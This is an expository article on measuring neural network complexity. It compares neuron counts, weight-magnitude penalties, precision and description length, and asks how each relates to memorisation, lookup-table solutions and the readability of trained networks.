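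No standard number format can hold these weights. Float64 can represent numbers almost as large as 2^1024, but it keeps only 53 significant binary digits and would lose the other 971. The network is also about as deep as it is large, because the selection and peeling steps run one after another. He and Papakonstantinou do not know whether a shallower network could do the same.

The result applies to L0 as well as to the neuron count. Dančík showed in 1996 that about 2^(n/2) ordinary gates can compute any function if each gate may have any number of inputs, but his circuits need about 2^n wires. Their complexity therefore shows up in the number of connections but not in the number of neurons. In He and Papakonstantinou's network, each neuron has a fixed number of inputs, so the connections also number about 2^(n/2), and both counts are small because the complexity is in the digits of the weights.

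### Counting the digits as well

He and Papakonstantinou propose a corrected size, called the precision size. It writes each weight as a fraction p/q in lowest terms and adds up the binary digits:

precision size = sum over all weights of (binary digits of |p| + binary digits of |q|)

By this measure, 127 takes 7 + 1 = 8 bits, 1/10 takes 1 + 4 = 5, and 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes 11 + 16 = 27. The fraction code of Lan and colleagues takes exactly twice as many bits, plus 3, for any nonzero weight. In both, the number of bits grows with the size of a whole number as well as its precision. The weight 2^1000 takes 1,002 bits by the first measure, although it has only one significant binary digit.

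The saving disappears under the corrected size. He and Papakonstantinou prove that, for large enough n, almost every function of n inputs needs a ReLU network with a precision size above 2^n/n. Ordinary circuits converted to neurons reach that bound up to a constant factor, so lookup networks no longer have an advantage. In the 20-input example, the stored numbers alone take about a million bits. One or two neurons with weights of +1 or −1 can replace a gate, and each such weight takes 2 bits, so 52,000 gates take a few hundred thousand bits.

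The gates take fewer bits than the truth table they reproduce because the precision size, like L0, doesn't count the bits needed to specify which neurons connect to which. The truth table has 1,048,576 entries, or about 20 bits for each of the 52,000 gates, and most of that information is in which earlier gates each gate reads.

The theorem is about almost every function, and almost every function is an arbitrary table with no short rule behind it. No network for such a function could be readable, whatever measure picked it. Readability suffers when a function does follow a rule but a lookup table takes fewer neurons than the rule, because a search for the fewest neurons would then select the table.

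### Memorising examples

Training usually starts from examples that make up a small part of a truth table. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves a similar result for this case. Given N labelled points that are not too close together, a ReLU network with about √N nonzero weights can label all of them correctly. The number of nonzero weights is L0, so the theorem applies directly to that measure.

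The network first projects the points onto a line, far enough apart that it can identify each one by a whole number. It divides the line into about √N intervals of about √N points each, and stores two long whole numbers for every interval. One contains the positions of the points, joined end to end, and the other contains their labels in the same order. When an input arrives, the network selects the pair of numbers for its interval, reads the positions one by one until one matches, and outputs the corresponding label. It is at most 12 neurons wide but about √N layers deep.

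Vardi and colleagues also show that if each weight has B binary digits, about N/B weights are necessary and sufficient to fit arbitrary labels on N examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, for any B up to √N. Fitting a million examples therefore takes about 100,000 weights with 10 digits each, or about 1,000 weights with 1,000 digits each. Using more than √N digits per weight does not reduce the number of weights further, because a ReLU network with W weights can fit arbitrary labels on at most about W² examples, however precise its weights are.

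The limit depends on the kind of neuron. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) compares networks by their VC-dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a network can label yes or no in every possible way as its weights vary. If every neuron is a hard on/off step, a network with W weights has a VC-dimension of about W log W, and extra precision cannot raise it. For 1,000 weights that is roughly 10,000 points, ignoring constants, whereas a deep ReLU network of the same size could reach about a million.

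Unlike an on/off unit, a ReLU can output a graded amount. The network needs this because, after extracting one digit, it has to pass the remaining digits to the next layer as a single number. A network made entirely of on/off units therefore cannot use this trick, though Bartlett and colleagues note that adding units that output their total input unchanged restores the extra capacity. Saturated sigmoid neurons come close to being on/off units.

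*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) adds a requirement that the label stay correct when the input moves slightly. It measures the allowed movement as a fraction of half the distance between the closest two points with different labels. For N = 1,000,000 points with 100 coordinates each, about √N weights are still enough if the fraction is below 0.00000002. At 0.02, the paper's construction needs on the order of N weights. The proven minimum at 0.02 is still close to √N, so a better construction might avoid some of the increase. At larger fractions, the proven minimum also rises.

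### One number for any dataset

With a suitable formula, a single parameter is enough. As Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018) explains, Steven Piantadosi showed that a simple function with one adjustable number can fit any scatter plot to any accuracy. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a version of the formula:

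f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here α is the one parameter, x is a value's position in the dataset (0, 1, 2 and so on), and τ is the number of binary digits of accuracy for each value.

The sine and arcsine make the function smooth. The underlying method is to write each value in binary with τ digits and join the digits into one number. With τ = 2, the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 become 11, 01 and 10, so the joined number is 0.110110 in binary, or 0.84375. Its first two digits give the first value. Multiplying by 2^τ = 4 shifts the digits two places to the left, giving 3.375. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.375, which is 0.0110 in binary, so the second value is 01, or 0.25. Repeating these two steps leaves 0.5, the third value.

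The parameter α has to be long enough to hold all the data. A thousand values with 8 binary digits each take about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones. Boué used the formula to reproduce drawings of animals, small colour images and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". He also encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in 760 binary digits. The function followed the index for those 95 days and then gave random values, because it had reached the end of the digits that held the data. He concludes that counting parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity and suggests minimum description length as a better one.

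This is consistent with the limit on ReLU networks. In Boué's formula, the factor 2^(xτ) moves directly to any position in the digits, and the sine function then discards the digits before that position. A ReLU network has to extract the digits step by step and needs neurons for each step, so it can't memorise an arbitrarily large dataset with one weight.

### Whether training could find such weights

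Working out the weights' digits for an arbitrary function means going through its whole truth table. In their third theorem, He and Papakonstantinou consider networks that a procedure can construct in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. They prove that these networks solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, however precise the weights are.

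The proof shows that an ordinary computer could run such a network exactly. A procedure that takes T steps can write at most about T digits in total. Numbers get longer as they pass through the layers, but a ReLU network only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights. No value therefore needs more than roughly T² digits, and exact arithmetic on numbers of that length takes polynomial time. If neurons could multiply each other's outputs, repeated squaring would double the number of digits at every step and the argument would fail.

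He and Papakonstantinou go further in their abstract, claiming that a polynomial-time procedure cannot reduce the neuron count in any non-trivial way. Their theorem rules out exponential savings, but it allows a network ten times smaller, or even a square-root saving. Vardi and colleagues' construction shows that such savings are possible. For N points that already lie on a line, it quickly sorts them and writes out their digits, and it uses about √N weights, where weights of a few digits each would need nearly N. The procedure in the theorem also receives only the number of inputs, while training receives data that it can copy into the weights.

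The theorem is even less informative about very small networks, because it describes what happens as n grows. At n = 20, the exponential procedure has to write down about a million answers, which a laptop can do in seconds. So computing time alone does not rule out a lookup table when someone searches for the smallest network for a small task.

Ordinary training faces other obstacles. Standard number formats are too short to hold long stored numbers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also changes weights in small steps according to the slope of the error, which gives little information about stored digits. In the prime-number example, the network's answer for inputs that end in 00 is no, yes, no and yes as the stored number goes from 0 to 3. The slope can at best point to a neighbouring value, and with 1,024 digits there are about 10^308 values to search.

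This makes it unlikely that gradient descent would find a long lookup table by itself, but does not prove that it can't. In 2021, Vardi and colleagues asked whether standard training can reach a network that memorises N examples with far fewer than N weights. In 2024, He and Papakonstantinou said that perhaps their most important open question was whether any training algorithm, even a very slow one, can use the extra precision of more precise weights.

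Measurements of ordinary language models suggest that training makes little use of extra digits. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that transformers trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, could memorise about 3.51 bits per weight. In float32, which has 16 more binary digits, the figure rose only to 3.83. These are averages over whole networks, so a few weights could still be finely tuned. Training also did not reward using fewer weights, and a search that rewards a low count might make more use of the available digits.

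## Penalising large weights

Unlike L0 and the neuron count, L1 and L2 have a slope at every weight value (except zero, for L1), so gradient descent can include either penalty in every step.

Small weights also limit how sharply the output reacts to the input. If a ReLU neuron has input weight w and output weight v, changing its input by δ changes its contribution to the network's output by at most |v| · |w| · δ. With both weights at 0.5 that is a quarter of δ, and with both at 127 it is about 16,000 times δ. A network whose output changes this much between neighbouring inputs can easily fit the noise in its training data.

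Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, turned this idea into a theorem. It covers two-layer networks of sigmoid neurons with n inputs, trained on m examples to answer yes or no. Suppose the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most A. Then, with high probability and ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors,

error on new inputs ≤ estimate from the training examples + A³ · √((log n)/m)

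The estimate counts training examples that the network gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. It does not include the number of weights, so a network with a million small weights can have a better guarantee than one with a thousand large weights.

For 100 inputs and a million examples, the last term is about 0.02 if A is 2 and about 2 if A is 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so in the second case the theorem gives no guarantee, though the network may still generalise well. In the conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett notes that small weights keep each sigmoid in the nearly straight middle of its curve, away from saturation, so the network behaves much like a linear one.

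### What L2 rewards in a ReLU network

L2 adds up the squares of individual weights, but in a ReLU network it ends up acting on whole neurons. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain why. Take a neuron that computes v · ReLU(w·x), where w is its list of input weights and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so

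(v/c) · ReLU(c · w·x) = v · ReLU(w·x)

The neuron computes the same function whatever c is, but its L2 penalty changes:

c²‖w‖² + v²/c²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c² = |v|/‖w‖. Both terms then equal |v| · ‖w‖, and the smallest possible penalty is

2 · |v| · ‖w‖

For example, a neuron with input weight 8 and output weight 1/2 has a penalty of 64.25. With c = 1/4, both weights become 2 and the penalty falls to 8. (A bias scales along with w.)

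At the minimum, the L2 penalty is therefore twice the sum of |v| · ‖w‖ over all neurons. Rescaling every neuron so that ‖w‖ = 1 turns this sum into an L1 penalty on the output weights. An output weight of zero removes the neuron, so L2 favours networks with few active neurons.

Unlike a count of neurons, the L2 penalty does not favour merging duplicates. Two identical neurons with w = v = 1 compute 2 · ReLU(x) at a penalty of 4, and one neuron with both weights equal to √2 computes the same function at the same penalty. An L1 penalty on both layers does favour merging them, since it is 4 for the two neurons and about 2.8 for the single one. The same minimisation turns this L1 penalty into a penalty on the square root of the product, which *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) proves in a more general form.

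If the network has a single input, its output is a line with one bend for each neuron, and |v| · |w| is the change of slope at that neuron's bend. L2 then penalises the total change of slope. A line that reaches a slope of 1 in one bend gets the same penalty as one that reaches it in ten. When the biases are not penalised, as Parhi and Nowak assume, the penalty doesn't depend on where the bends are, so a bend at x = 0.02234 adds no more to it than the same bend at 0.

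These results describe the best network under the penalty, which training may not find. *PathProx* (2022) reports that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions the theory allows. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons on four points from a curve that two neurons can represent. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, while its neurons still pointed in many different directions. Weight decay then shrank the neurons, and by pass 80,000 the active ones had gathered into two tight groups, each acting like a single neuron. Such duplicates are to be expected, because the penalty doesn't reward merging them. With other curves, the neurons settled into more directions than the curve needed.

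Weight decay seems to matter for this kind of simplification. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) studies weights written as products of several factors. It proves that training from arbitrary starting values without weight decay can leave unnecessary weights nonzero, however long it runs.

### Adding with angles

The best-known readable network trained with weight decay does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay. The network quickly memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly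 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

The trained network turns each number into angles. For a frequency k, it represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, and does the same for b. It combines them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to get the cosine and sine for a + b. Each possible answer c then gets a score:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

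If c is the correct answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would be enough to rank the correct answer first, but only narrowly, with a score of 1 against 0.998 for the best wrong answer. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. To get the same lead from one frequency, the network would need a signal about 300 times as strong, which would require much larger weights. A penalty on large weights therefore favours using several frequencies, whereas a search for the fewest neurons might produce a solution with only one.

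Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by removing parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the error much larger, and removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. During training, the sum of squared weights fell while the network developed this method, and fell sharply as it lost the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the network never generalised.

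Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. For a network whose weights have a fixed total size, the margin is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the input where that lead is smallest. As a magnitude penalty becomes very weak, the network that minimises the objective approaches the largest possible margin. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the largest margin requires each neuron to use a single frequency.

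They also constructed an alternative, a lookup table with two neurons for each pair of inputs. For modulus 113 it needs 25,538 neurons, and every weight is 0, ±1 or ±1/4. It always gives the right answer, but its margin is smaller, so the penalty favours the solution that uses angles. The proof applies to networks whose neurons square their input, trained with a penalty that adds the cubes of the neurons' sizes. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary L2 penalty, the result held only approximately, with about 90% of a typical neuron's power in one frequency.

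Later work has complicated this account. According to the theorem, a network should use every frequency (56 for modulus 113), but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which simpler networks used every frequency, transformers used far fewer, and different training settings produced different circuits. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how the neurons combine. In their network of 512 ReLU neurons, each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency, and neurons with the same frequency are shifted relative to one another so that the noise cancels. A neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights. Weight decay later removes what remains of the memorised answers, so it explains only part of the network's structure.

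### Whether a solution in waves is readable

None of this is obvious from the raw weights. A neuron has a weight for each possible input, and these weights follow a cosine curve, so few of them are round numbers. Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves.

The result meets the main test of readability, because a person with a table of cosines can follow the rule and predict the network's answers on new pairs. The transform is also reversible, so it adds no information. It shows that a neuron's 113 input weights are close to a curve with just three parameters, which are its frequency, height and shift. The lookup table has simple weights, but a person reading it gets only a list of 12,769 answers.

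The modular addition network is readable only after somebody has found the right transform. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Someone studying another task would have to find another way to rewrite the weights, and L2 does not make that easier.

### A counter built from weights of 127

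The main evidence against magnitude penalties comes from Lan, Chemla and Katzir. Their task uses strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is fixed, so a network that has counted the a's can predict it perfectly.

They built a correct network by hand. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries a few memory values from one step to the next. Each memory value changes by the rule

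new memory = f · old memory + i · g

Here f and i are sigmoids that act as gates, and g is a tanh.

The biases of f and i are both 127. Since σ(127) differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁵, both gates stay fully open and the memory adds g at each step. The weight into g is +127 from the symbol a and −127 from b, so g is +1 after an a and −1 after a b. For aaabbb, the memory goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Two more memory values hold a constant 1.

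A third gate controls which memory value the rest of the network receives. It has weights of 254 and biases of −127, so its total is +127 for the value that goes with the current symbol and −127 for the other two. After a b, the gate passes on the counter. The final layer then predicts another b if the counter is above zero and the end of the string if it is zero. After an a, the final layer gives 70% to another a and 30% to a b, which are the probabilities used to generate the strings.

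Saturation matters because small errors accumulate. If f were 0.9999, the counter would end at about −0.5 after 73 a's and 73 b's. In general, a gate at 1 − δ leaves an error of about n²δ after n a's and n b's. Only the final layer has weights that are not round numbers. These weights set the probabilities, and the counting does not depend on their exact digits.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. They varied the amount of data, the starting weights and the methods for preventing overfitting, including L1 and L2. The network with the lowest error on validation data used early stopping and neither penalty. It handled every string up to n = 72, although the longest training string had n = 21. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. One of its memory values works as a counter but drifts slightly below zero by the end, which is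 what a leaking gate would cause. On strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

### How each objective ranks the two networks

Lan, Chemla and Katzir also calculated each objective for many variations of the two networks. The table gives the lowest value they found around each network.

| Objective | Around the correct network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
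| Error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Error + L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Error + L1, λ = 1 | 2,480 | 163 |
| Error + L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Error + L2, λ = 1 | 372,000 | 420 |
| Description length (MDL) | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Both magnitude penalties favour the trained network, and L2 does so by a factor of almost 900. The squares of the hand-built network's weights add up to about 404,000, nearly all of it from the weights of 127 and 254. The best nearby variation under L2 had slightly smaller weights and 99.87% accuracy. Under L1, the best variation was fully accurate at λ = 0.1 but got nothing right at λ = 1.

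Description length reverses the ranking, and the correct network scores better than all its tested neighbours. The weight 127 has a short code when written as a fraction, while many of the trained network's weights are fractions with long codes.

Values of λ from 0.1 to 1 are heavy for networks of this kind, but a lighter penalty would not change the ranking unless λ were tiny. The two errors agree to three decimal places, so the trained network's error can be at most about 0.001 higher, and the correct network would rank above it only if λ were below about 0.0000000025. Another network, trained without early stopping, has an error of 0.357. This is lower than the correct network's error because the trained network has fitted chance patterns in the training sample, and it ranks above the correct network at any λ, including zero.

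The trained network's failure on long strings adds almost nothing to the error because such strings are so rare. With these odds, only about five strings in a trillion have an n of 73 or more. Almost any penalty on size can therefore outweigh the benefit of counting correctly.

A fairer test would use smaller weights in the hand-built network, since 127 is more than it needs. In float32, σ(18) already rounds to exactly 1. Replacing each 127 with 18, and each 254 with 36, would reduce the sum of squares to about 9,000, which is still more than 20 times the trained network's score.

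A correct LSTM might score even lower, because only f has to be saturated for it to count. The input gate can be half open and g can be smaller than 1, as long as each b cancels exactly one a. Lan, Chemla and Katzir acknowledge that L1 or L2 might favour another perfect network, though they think this is unlikely. Their comparison is strong evidence that L2 steers training away from this readable design, but weaker evidence that it does so for every correct one.

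The conflict also depends on the type of neuron. A ReLU neuron can keep the count with three weights, +1 on its own previous value, +1 on a and −1 on b, whose squares add up to only 3. Training may still miss this solution. Lan, Chemla and Katzir cite a 2023 proof by El-Naggar and colleagues that, in a simple ReLU network, the weights that count correctly are not those that minimise the usual error measures. The weight that carries the count forward must also be exactly 1, and weight decay pulls it below that. Even at 0.9999, the count would shrink slightly at every step, as it would in the LSTM.

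### Large round weights and large tuned weights

A readable design can therefore contain large weights, provided that they are round, like the 127 that holds a gate open.

Other large weights have to be exact, like the stored numbers in He and Papakonstantinou's lookup networks. A stored 93, or 1011101 in binary, would hold seven yes/no answers. The L2 penalty is 8,649 for the 93 and 16,129 for the 127, which works as a simple switch, so L2 favours the weight that has to be exact. The fraction code doesn't favour the switch either, because it uses 19 bits for each weight.

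L2 heavily penalises storing a number with a thousand digits as a single huge weight. But a deep network can avoid this penalty by packing the digits into a fraction below 1, with each digit worth a quarter of the one before. Each layer extracts one digit and multiplies the rest by 4 to bring up the next, so no weight has to be large. An error in the stored number also grows fourfold at every layer, so after ten layers it is about a million times as large. In a deep network, small weights therefore do not guarantee that small changes have small effects.

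## Counting the bits of precision in each weight

A penalty on precision depends on how many digits each weight stores, regardless of the weight's size. Rounding the large weights of the hand-built LSTM counter to one significant binary digit changes 127 to 128 and 254 to 256, but every gate stays as open or as shut as before. Rounding the stored 10 in the prime-number table in the same way changes it to 8, and the network no longer recognises 5 as prime. A rule built from switches survives rounding because each weight only needs to be well past some threshold, but a finely tuned solution breaks because it depends on the later digits.

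### What a tolerance costs

Suppose a weight can lie anywhere in a range of width R, and the network still works if the weight is off by up to d/2 in either direction. It is then enough to choose among values spaced d apart. There are R/d of them, and picking one takes

bits = log₂(R/d)

For a range from −10 to 10, R is 20. If steps of 0.1 are fine enough, there are 200 possible values and the weight takes about 7.6 bits. If the network needs steps of 0.000000001, there are 20 billion possible values and the weight takes about 34 bits. Each extra decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits. The size of the weight does not appear in the formula.

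This measure differs from counting significant digits when a weight is round but must be exact. The ReLU counter multiplies its previous value by 1 at each step. To count 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's without drifting by more than a half, that weight must be within about 0.0000005 of 1. With a range from −30 to 30, the formula gives it 26 bits. The bias that holds the LSTM's gate open can be anything from 18 to 30, so it gets only 2.3 bits. But a person can easily read the ReLU counter's exact 1, which takes just one significant binary digit to write, so counting digits is the better guide to readability for weights like this.

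### Noisy weights and flat minima

The idea of penalising precision during training goes back to Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They showed that L2 is a crude description length. If a code writes every weight to the same fine precision and uses a bell curve centred on zero to give shorter strings to smaller weights, the length grows with the square of the weight. Such a code uses as many digits for a weight that could be rough as for one that must be exact, which they called "a terrible waste of bits".

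Their alternative was to make each weight noisy. A weight becomes a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and training adjusts both. Noise adds error, so σ stays small only where the network needs an accurate value. If sender and receiver have agreed in advance on a bell curve centred on zero with spread s, the cost of the weight is

bits = log₂(s/σ) + (σ² + μ² − s²)/(2s² · ln 2)

The first term is the tolerance formula, with s as the range and σ as the tolerance. The second term still adds bits for distance from zero. When s is 1 and μ is 0, a weight with σ = 0.01 takes about 5.9 bits, and one with σ = 1 takes none.

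Noise reduces the number of bits counted for sending a weight, even though the sender has to pick an exact value. The sender picks that value at random from the bell curve, and a receiver who reruns the training can work out which random choices the sender made. Those choices could carry another message, so their bits don't count towards the weight's total.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on 105 peptide molecules, using a network of 521 weights to predict how effective each molecule was. On new molecules, the network's squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average, compared with 0.967 without any penalty and 0.317 with carefully chosen weight decay. The weights settled into three fairly sharp clusters, partly because the code could adapt to give common values short strings. A few repeated values are one sign of a readable network, although Hinton and van Camp did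 not work out what rule these weights followed. The penalty had to start at a twentieth of its full strength, because starting at full strength made all the weights equal and the network just guessed the average.

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) searched for weights surrounded by a large box in which the network's outputs barely change. The length of each side is the tolerance of one weight, so a larger box means fewer bits. Their code specifies each weight by repeatedly halving its range. Suppose a weight between −10 and 10 can be anywhere from 2 to 5. The upper half of the range is 0 to 10, the lower half of that is 0 to 5, and the upper half of that is 2.5 to 5, which lies inside the tolerated interval. These three choices take three bits, and the formula gives log₂(20/3), or about 2.7 bits.

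In one experiment, a network had to decide whether a point's x-coordinate was positive, using 200 noisy examples of which about 5% had the wrong label. The search for a large box left only one of the network's 20 hidden neurons active, with a weight of 30 or −30 from x, the largest size allowed, and no weight from y. The neuron therefore switches on the sign of x, which is the correct rule. Over ten runs, the error was at most 0.25 percentage points above the lowest possible, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points for ordinary training. Weight decay would have penalised such a large weight, but a precision penalty favours it because the neuron is saturated.

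Measuring one weight at a time has two weaknesses. First, the cost changes when a ReLU neuron is rescaled, although the neuron's function does not. If a neuron has ten input weights and one output weight, doubling the input weights and halving the output weight also doubles each input weight's tolerance and halves the output weight's, so the total cost falls by nine bits. (Counting significant binary digits avoids this.)

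The other weakness is that weights can compensate for each other. Suppose a network uses only the sum of two weights, and the sum must be right to within a step of 0.1. With R = 20, each weight seems to cost 7.6 bits when the other stays fixed, or about 15 in all. But about one in 200 of all possible pairs has an acceptable sum, so singling out a working pair takes only 7.6 bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this version for whole networks:

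bits = log₂(volume of all weight settings / volume of settings that work about equally well)

The study estimated how fast the second volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models in which it shrank faster were harder to compress, and for much of training the estimate tracked the number of bits the models needed when their weights were rounded. So precision can be measured jointly across the weights of large models, but the study did not test whether models that need fewer bits are easier to read.

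### Rounding weights to a few values

Engineers usually limit precision by rounding the weights (quantization), because this also saves memory. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, published in 2017, describes storing each weight in a limited number of bits as the practical way to benefit from noisy weights. Rounding can also happen during training. The network runs with rounded weights, while a full-precision copy accumulates the small updates until they are enough to move a rounded weight to its next allowed value.

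The most popular extreme allows only the values −1, 0 and 1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits per weight. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes converting a language model with 752 million weights to these three values. On the ten tasks where the converted model still had measurable ability, it kept 77% of the original's performance on average. Models trained with these values from the start can match full-precision ones, according to *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026). A language model can therefore do much of what it does without individually tuned weights.

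The label "three values" slightly understates the precision of these weights. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026) reports about 1.64 bits for each rounded weight, but groups of weights have their own scales and offsets, so the numbers that the model multiplies by can take many distinct values. Other parts of the model stay at higher precision. The experiments measure accuracy and memory use, not readability, and a person inspecting such a model would still find hundreds of millions of unlabelled signs.

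### From one-bit weights to logic

The link to readability is clearer when the neurons' outputs are also limited to two values. A neuron with weights of +1 and −1 then turns on when enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights. For example, with weights +1, +1 and −1 and a threshold at zero, it turns on when at least two of these three conditions hold: the first input is on, the second is on, the third is off.

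Programs that reason about logical formulas can answer questions about such a network exactly. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) discusses using them to check whether any small change to an input flips the network's answer, and to count the changes that do. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) traces a decision step by step. In its example, flipping the second of two inputs changes the answer, and the trace shows that the change passes through one neuron while the other neuron's output stays the same. That network is tiny, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work.

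Some researchers build logic into the network from the start. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025), each neuron has two inputs and computes one of the 16 possible logical functions of them. During training each neuron uses a smooth blend of these functions, but the finished network keeps only one per neuron, so ordinary algebra software can extract its rules and simplify them. The networks in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) similarly learn IF-THEN rules from medical and industrial data. Both kinds of network produce readable rules, but they limit what each neuron can compute as well as its precision, so they don't show that low precision alone would make the rules readable.

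Low precision isn't always necessary for readability either. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, trains networks to imitate automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. In these automata the moves are random, and each weight in the network is the probability of moving from one state to another. A weight of 0.3719 takes many more bits than a weight of 1, but it is still easy to interpret because its position in the network shows which move it describes.

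### Extracting a machine and proving that it works

An automaton is a table that lists, for each state and symbol, what to do and which state comes next. If a trained network behaves like one, its internal values should cluster around a limited number of points, and rounding the values to those points should give the table. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) used this approach to turn small recurrent networks into Python programs. One network's internal values lay on a grid, and the grid positions represented a pair of whole numbers.

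Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, went further and proved that the extracted machines are correct. Their networks work on a grid of cells, like a child doing sums on squared paper. At each step, a network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. It learns from recordings of an expert program that show what the expert read, wrote and did next, but not the expert's internal state. Each symbol x has its own matrix A[x], which updates the network's list of internal values h:

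new h = A[x] · old h

Several networks trained on only 25 binary additions, with numbers of at most three digits, could add numbers of 5,000 digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of ones takes about 50 million steps, all of which must be correct. Passing such a long test still doesn't prove that a network can add numbers of any length. Papazov and colleagues built a machine that matches the expert on every addition within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no general procedure can determine how long a test would have to be, so they extracted tables and checked those instead.

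They had two ways of doing it. One runs the network on random inputs, collects its internal values and treats any two that lie within a distance ε as the same state. If the resulting table contradicts itself, the program halves ε and tries again. The other uses a variant in which the matrices contain probabilities. Further training adds a penalty for undecided ones:

penalty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

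Two options at 0.5 each give a penalty of 0.5, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.18, and a single option at 1 gives zero. Once the probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1, the program keeps the largest in each column and reads off the table.

GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs for eight extracted machines, and the researchers verified them with proof-checking programs. Some of the machines add or multiply binary or decimal numbers of any length, and one is a universal machine that can run any program for a simple kind of computer. The universal machine came from a network with 4,335 weights, trained on recordings of five programs. The expert's own version has 15 states and 9 symbols, so its table has 135 entries, which a person could go through one by one.

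The proofs apply to the tables. To extend them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues must assume that the internal values never stray too far from the points that stand for states. In the probability version, the correct action must lead every other by more than the stray probability plus twice the rounding error. If the lead is 0.9, a stray probability of 0.01 does no harm. They support the assumption with measurements but did not prove it for every possible run.

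This is the best evidence so far that training can reach an exact, readable machine by small steps. It is weaker evidence for a precision penalty, because the ordinary version had no penalty on undecided values and still produced five of the eight machines, including both decimal ones. The probability version is easier to read but harder to train, and it could not fit even small sets of decimal examples. The recordings also included every move the expert made, which is far more help than a network gets from questions and answers alone.

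### Many cheap weights

Limiting each weight to one bit does not limit the number of weights. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) notes that binary networks need considerably more neurons than ordinary networks do to reach acceptable accuracy. Someone trying to read a binary network therefore has simpler connections to follow, but many more of them.

Even one binary neuron can be awkward to turn into logic. A majority vote among 21 inputs can be described briefly as "at least 11 are on", but a list of its sufficient conditions has 352,716 entries, one for each group of 11 inputs. The short description helps only if a person can name the inputs, and in a deep network most of the inputs are themselves votes. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) found a related problem for computers. In binary networks, a standard way of dividing credit for the output among the inputs is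 intractable to compute in general, even if the number of layers is fixed, but becomes manageable if the width is fixed.

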